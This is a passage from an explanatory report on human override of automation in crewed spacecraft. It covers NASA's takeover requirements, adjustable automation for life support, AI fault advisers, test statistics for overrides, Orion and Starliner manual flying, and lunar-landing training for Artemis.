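| V2 10165 | The ability to override and shut down automation safely | The crew stop a pump that is emptying a tank |
| V2 10168 | A safe way for a person to take over after a failure | The crew run a scrubber's valves by hand |
| V2 10173 | Safe operation if a person does not take over when asked | The scrubber keeps running while the crew sleep |
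| V2 10178 | Manual activation of emergency responses without using a display | A fixed button starts the response to a fire |

The introduction to the automation clauses, V2 10161 to V2 10174, waives them when the time to effect is too short for successful human intervention. This is sensible for V2 10165, the override clause. Read literally, though, it also waives V2 10173, which requires the system to stay safe when nobody takes over. NASA probably didn't intend this, since that protection matters most when time is short. The exception doesn't affect V2 10178, the emergency button clause, which is outside this group.

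The exception also gives no number of seconds. NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions*, a checklist of the evidence developers must supply, helps by requiring an analysis of time to effect and timings of crew procedures to compare with it. A reviewer can use these to challenge a claim that the crew would be too slow. Such a claim would be hard to defend for a scrubber in a 100-cubic-metre cabin.

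### Automating part of a procedure

Ground controllers have done much of the routine life support work on the International Space Station. *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) reported that controllers sent thousands of commands a year to the life support equipment by following written instructions. The procedure for activating the air-cleaning system was nineteen pages long. At each step, the person following it had to find the right page on a separate display, press a button and check that a reading had changed.

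The three engineers proposed adjustable automation, in which the user chooses which steps the software performs. In a manual step, a person sends the command and checks the result. In a step that requires consent, the software sends the command once a person approves, which puts the human in the loop. In an automatic step, the software sends the command without asking for approval, and the human is on the loop if someone is watching. Some steps must stay manual because the equipment has no electronic command for them or no sensor to confirm that they worked.

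They planned to try this on an experimental water distiller at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Before starting the distiller, the software would check that coolant was flowing, the vacuum was normal and the feed tank was full. A later step filled a loop with purified water, and the software would abort the step if it took more than 60 seconds. A user who made that step manual would turn the valves, but the software would still check that it was safe to begin.

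This arrangement keeps a person practised at the steps they choose to do, while keeping the automatic checks. Its weakness is that the software must infer what the person has done from sensor readings, or ask them. If it doesn't detect that someone has closed a valve, its next command could be wrong. The 2007 paper mainly describes a design. Kortenkamp and colleagues had run procedures for the station's electrical system on a detailed simulation, but the distiller tests were still to come.

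NASA later tried giving a station crew more of this work. For about seven months in 2014 and 2015, astronauts used onboard software to manage some laptops and a machine that tests recycled water for organic compounds, both of which ground controllers normally managed. This is good evidence that a crew can take over routine management. But a failure in either system would not have quickly endangered anyone, so the trial couldn't show how a crew would cope with a failing scrubber and no help from the ground.

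### AI in life support

Researchers have mostly tried AI as an adviser. Daphne-AT, an assistant from Texas A&M University, compares sensor readings with a database of known faults and suggests likely causes. Volunteers have used it on simulated faults in a mock spacecraft in Houston. Engineers in Germany have trained models on data from Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station, to flag unusual readings. In July 2025 the crew of China's Tiangong station began using Wukong AI, a language model that answers questions and helps plan work. Public accounts don't describe it as controlling the station's air or water.

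No learned model appears to control life support on any crewed spacecraft or space habitat today. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a learned model that control while people depended on it. NASA's rules allow for such systems but require approval for every use of AI in flight software before deployment. Developers must also show that the confidence levels displayed for critical AI decisions are correct, which is difficult for the same reasons as with learned driving software.

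It is hard to train a model to diagnose life support faults because serious failures are rare and each habitat has different equipment. Uncrewed lunar lander tests that leave out life support won't add data on it. A model can learn normal readings and flag abnormal ones, but it may have no earlier example to help it identify the fault.

A learned monitor may raise too many false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that it checks the cabin every minute and wrongly reports a fault in one check out of 10,000. That is about one false alarm a week. If real faults occur twice a year, the crew will get about 26 false alarms for each real one, and may start ignoring them. Requiring several abnormal readings in a row would reduce the false alarms if their causes are brief. It would also delay real alarms by a few minutes, which is acceptable when a scrubber fails but not when the cabin has a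 large hole.

A learned monitor is therefore better suited to slow faults, where it can work at the consent level. It could flag a scrubber valve that might be stuck, and a crew member could check the valve and measure the carbon dioxide with a handheld meter before approving a repair. Fast leaks need a simple pressure alarm that works without the model and a hatch the crew can close by hand.

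## Testing an override before relying on it

Before anyone depends on an override, a developer can find most of its weaknesses by making the automation fail on purpose and watching what ordinary operators do. Timing a recovery is useful only if operators notice the failure and the control works, so those tests come first.

### Five tests in order

| Test | How to run it | A case that suggests why |
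|---|---|---|
| 1. The control works with the automation failed | Break the software in several ways and check that a person's command still reaches the equipment | Nauka, whose thrusters nobody aboard the space station could switch off |
| 2. Typical operators notice the failure unprompted | Don't tell them which session contains a failure | Asiana 214, whose crew missed the change to HOLD |
| 3. They finish the task in the time available | Time them from the fault to stable control | The Uber test car in Tempe |
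| 4. They succeed after the longest expected gap in practice | Allow no warm-up | Progress M-34, about four months after its operator's last simulator session |
| 5. Using the control by mistake does no harm | Operate it in every phase while the automation is healthy | SpaceShipTwo's feather lock, though that was a routine control |

Engineers should test an override in three kinds of computer failure: when the computer stops, when it freezes with its last command still in force, and when it runs normally on bad data, as on Qantas 72. An override may work in one of these conditions and not in another, so pressing the disconnect button on a working system is a poor test.

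To test whether operators notice a failure, experimenters need long sessions, most of them uneventful. Any takeover in an uneventful session is needless, so counting these takeovers gives an estimate of q in the earlier comparison of risks. The sessions with failures give an estimate of r, and the mistaken-use test gives an estimate of h. Only p, the chance that the automation fails fatally, has to come from elsewhere.

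Operators should be tested after the longest gap in practice they might really have. For a lunar crew, that gap runs from the last simulator session to the landing, including any delay in orbit. If crews fail the test, they need to practise more often or take a simulator with them.

### How many runs are enough

If operators succeed with probability s on each run, the chance of n successes in a row is sⁿ. For s = 0.95, the chance of 59 successes in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. An override that works 95% of the time or less would therefore rarely get through 59 runs without a failure, so engineers say that 59 clean runs support a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. For any target rate s, the number of clean runs needed at the same confidence is n = ln 0.05 / ln s, rounded up.

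| Success rate to support, with 95% confidence | Runs if none fails | Runs if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The required rescue rate should come from the comparison of risks. In the earlier invented example, where the automation failed on one trip in 1,500, the override broke even when people rescued 60% of failing trips. Six test runs, all successful, would support that rate. Few overrides need a 99% rescue rate to be worth having, but a developer who claims one should have enough test runs to support it.

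A good override can also fail a strict test. One that succeeds 98% of the time has only about a 30% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. The developer should choose the number of runs and permitted failures in advance, because testing until the results look good will eventually produce good results by chance. If the developer redesigns the override after a failure, the count restarts.

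The formula works only if the runs are independent, and 59 runs by three pilots are not. Suppose that one pilot in ten can't do the task at all and the others always succeed. If three pilots are chosen at random, there is a 73% chance that all three can do the task, in which case all 59 runs would succeed. If 59 different pilots flew one run each, the chance that every run would succeed is about 0.2%. NASA doesn't have 59 lunar crews, but it could substitute pilots with similar training.

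### Forewarned test pilots

A test pilot who knows that the guidance will fail in the next minute doesn't have to notice the failure, which is the hardest part of the task. Suppose that forewarned pilots recover on 98% of runs. That figure measures only the last step, carrying out the response. If ordinary crews notice the failure in time on 80% of flights, choose the right response on 90% of those, and then carry it out as reliably as the test pilots, their overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.98, or about 71%.

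In its investigation of the 2009 Hudson River landing, the NTSB had pilots fly the loss of both engines in a simulator. Pilots who turned toward an airport at once reached a runway in eight of 15 usable runs. When investigators added a 35-second delay in one run, to allow for recognising the bird strike and deciding what to do, the pilot couldn't reach the runway. Boeing also made its test too easy when it assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond within four seconds and tested this without the other alarms that a failed angle-of-attack vane sets off.

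### The Cooper-Harper scale

Test pilots are better suited to judging how a vehicle handles. George Cooper of NASA and Robert Harper of Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory published the standard scale for this in 1969. The pilot flies a defined task and then answers up to three questions, stopping at the first "no".

| Question | Rating if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Can the pilot keep control? | 10 |
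| Can the pilot perform adequately with a tolerable workload? | 7, 8 or 9 |
| Is the vehicle satisfactory without improvement? | 4, 5 or 6 |

If all three answers are yes, the rating is 1, 2 or 3. Within each group, a higher number generally means the pilot has to work harder to make up for the vehicle's faults.

The engineers must define "adequate" performance before the flight, along with a stricter "desired" standard. For a lunar landing, "adequate" might mean touching down within 20 metres of the chosen spot, and "desired" within 10 (both figures are invented). A rating applies only to a particular task in particular conditions. A pilot could rate the same lander 2 in a slow descent over flat ground and 7 when they have to avoid a crater late in the descent.

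An average rating can hide a problem that one pilot found. Ratings of 2, 2, 2 and 6 average 3, which appears to meet NASA's requirement for a rating of 1 to 3, even though one of the four pilots found serious deficiencies. An engineer should ask what that pilot was doing differently. The requirement also applies only to a spacecraft with no faults, but crews may need manual control most when something has broken.

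### Flying Orion by hand on Artemis II

During Artemis II, which flew four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, the crew tested Orion's handling by flying the capsule by hand, repeatedly approaching and backing away from the rocket's detached upper stage (David, 2026, *Artemis II pilot thanks NASA for letting him fly Orion by hand*). NASA had planned for them to start about 90 metres away and close to about 10.

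The crew had no radar or other digital ranging system. Victor Glover, the pilot, told David that all four of them helped judge distance by looking out of the window or at camera pictures on the cockpit displays. The upper stage is about 5 metres wide, so its apparent width would have grown from about 3 degrees at 90 metres to 28 degrees at 10, which is a strong visual cue for a slow approach. Tsibliyev also had to judge distance from a picture when he steered Progress M-34 toward Mir, but his target was hard to make out against the clouds.

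Glover said that Orion "flew marvelously" and that he was still amazed NASA had trusted the crew to fly it that way. Reid Wiseman, the commander, said it "handled incredibly well". NASA (2026) reports that the crew completed the demonstration, but the agency doesn't appear to have published their Cooper-Harper ratings or measurements of how accurately they flew.

The pilots' comments are good evidence that Orion is easy to fly slowly near another spacecraft when its systems are working normally. They are weaker evidence about taking over from failed automation, because the crew had rehearsed the task and knew when it would begin. The crew also didn't dock, which requires finer control in the last few metres.

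### Starliner's lost thrusters

Starliner's crewed flight in June 2024 shows how quickly manual handling can deteriorate. Butch Wilmore flew the capsule by hand on the first day and found it precise. The next day, he noticed it had become sluggish as thrusters that push it forward failed near the space station. After four had failed, he no longer had full control of the capsule's movement.

Wilmore held the capsule in place until controllers in Houston could restart the thrusters, and they asked him to take his hands off the controls during the restart. They recovered four of the five failed thrusters, and the software completed the docking. The rescue depended on the pilot, the ground controllers and the automation in turn, so a test with only a pilot in a simulator would have missed the handovers between them.

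Ground tests that summer suggested that heat had made seals in the thrusters swell and restrict the flow of propellant. The thrusters sat close together and fired repeatedly, so heat could affect several of them at once. An engineer who assumed that thrusters fail independently would probably consider five failures on one approach too unlikely to simulate. Developers should choose simulated failures by looking for causes that could disable several parts together.

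NASA brought Starliner back empty that September because it wasn't confident enough in the thrusters to put the crew aboard. The capsule landed safely under automatic control. In February 2026 the agency released the results of its investigation, blaming hardware failures, gaps in testing and poor leadership. It classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, citing the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the financial cost. Nobody was hurt and the crew regained control, so the classification reflected what could have happened. This is sensible, because a developer shouldn't treat a failure as harmless just because an override succeeded.

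### Training for a lunar landing

Apollo commanders practised landing in a free-flying machine because no other aircraft handled like a lunar lander. A hovering craft must tilt by about 17 degrees on the Moon to accelerate sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared, but only about 3 degrees on Earth. A pilot used to helicopters would therefore expect far too much sideways acceleration from a small tilt.

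The Lunar Landing Training Vehicle was an open frame with a jet engine pointing straight down. The pilot climbed to a few hundred feet on the jet, then throttled it back until it supported five-sixths of the vehicle's weight. Rockets held up the remaining sixth, which is what the vehicle would have weighed on the Moon. A gimbal kept the jet vertical when the frame tilted, and the pilot steered down to the runway with controls like the lunar module's.

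Three of the five research and training vehicles crashed, including one from which Neil Armstrong ejected at about 200 feet in May 1968, but all three pilots survived. Some NASA managers wanted to stop the flights, but the astronauts insisted on keeping them. All six commanders who landed on the Moon had flown the trainer, and Armstrong said the lunar module had handled much like it. Nobody knows how the landings would have gone without this training, but it let commanders practise with real motion and real consequences, which a fixed simulator couldn't offer.

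Starship crews may not get an equivalent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised the problem in *NASA* (2025), its annual review of NASA's major projects. According to a passage quoted in The Space Bucket's *Is The Lunar Starship Program On Schedule?*, the crew must be able to land Starship by hand in some scenarios, but NASA was concerned that the planned facilities could not train them "to a mastery level". NASA thought this could raise the chance of losing the vehicle and crew during landing.

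The passage concerns what the facilities can do, including how well they prepare astronauts for descent conditions, not how many hours of training crews will get. Payload's *US Moon Landers Face Risks From Fire, Mass, and Prop Transfer* describes the facilities as SpaceX's. NASA planned to define the training requirements better by the critical design review, then due in 2025. That review had not yet happened when NASA's inspector general reported in March 2026, so the training plan may be late too.

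Starship's height makes it hard to build a realistic trainer. If the crew sit 20 metres above the centre of mass (an assumed figure) and the lander tilts at 5 degrees per second, the cabin swings sideways at about 1.7 metres per second. An Apollo commander 2 metres above the centre would have moved at a tenth of that speed. A Starship pilot could easily mistake the cabin's swing for the whole lander drifting. NASA also trains astronauts in helicopters in the Colorado mountains. These flights are good practice for judging slopes and choosing a landing place, but not for learning how Starship will respond to the controls.

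### What the lander demonstrations will leave untested

SpaceX and Blue Origin must each land on the Moon without a crew before carrying astronauts there. These flights will provide evidence about p, but almost none about r. NASA also plans to try test versions of both landers in Earth orbit during Artemis III, a 14-day mission in 2027 with four astronauts in Orion.

| | Blue Moon | Starship |
|---|---|---|
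| Artemis III, in Earth orbit | Crew evaluate the cabin, controls and life support for about two days | Orion docks for up to two hours; the crew don't go inside |
| Uncrewed lunar landing | No life support or airlock required | No life support, airlock or elevator required |

NASA officials told the agency's inspector general that leaving life support out of the uncrewed landings was a careful choice based on risk, cost and schedule, SpacePolicyOnline reports. The inspector general objected that NASA would lose the chance to learn how the equipment is affected by lunar dust, which clogged filters and stuck to seals during Apollo. Artemis III can't provide that information because it will stay in Earth orbit, where there is no lunar dust.

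Leaving out equipment also changes how the lander flies. If the test vehicle weighs 10% less than the crewed one, the same thrust accelerates it about 11% more, so engineers have to correct for the difference before using the flight to predict how the crewed lander will handle.

NASA says the Starship test article for Artemis III will be a Version 3 Starship with a docking system added to its nose. NASA and SpaceX will study how well they can control the two spacecraft while they are joined. That control has become more important since October, when NASA announced that Starship would push Orion from Earth orbit to the Moon. But the astronauts won't be able to try a seat, a window or a hand controller in Starship. Unless the two cabin demonstrations that SpaceX has added to its contract include a crewed flight, the first people to use Starship's cabin in space may be those who land in it.

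There will be little time to act on what the tests reveal. SpaceX expects to attempt its uncrewed landing in late 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA*, and NASA wants astronauts on the Moon in 2028. Blue Origin still had a lot of work to do before its critical design review, which GAO's *NASA* (2026) put in December 2026. Wall (2026) noted in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* that NASA had not set a firm date for Artemis III when it published the mission plan on 23 October. NASA doesn't appear to have changed the plan by mid-November.

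NASA could still use Artemis III to test part of the manual landing. NASA says that after the Starship docking, the crew will have up to five more days in orbit for other work, including human-factors assessments. They could fly landings on a portable simulator, with unexpected failures and no warm-up. Four astronauts are too few to establish a success rate, but the results would show whether any of them flew noticeably worse after more than a week of weightlessness than in their last session on the ground.
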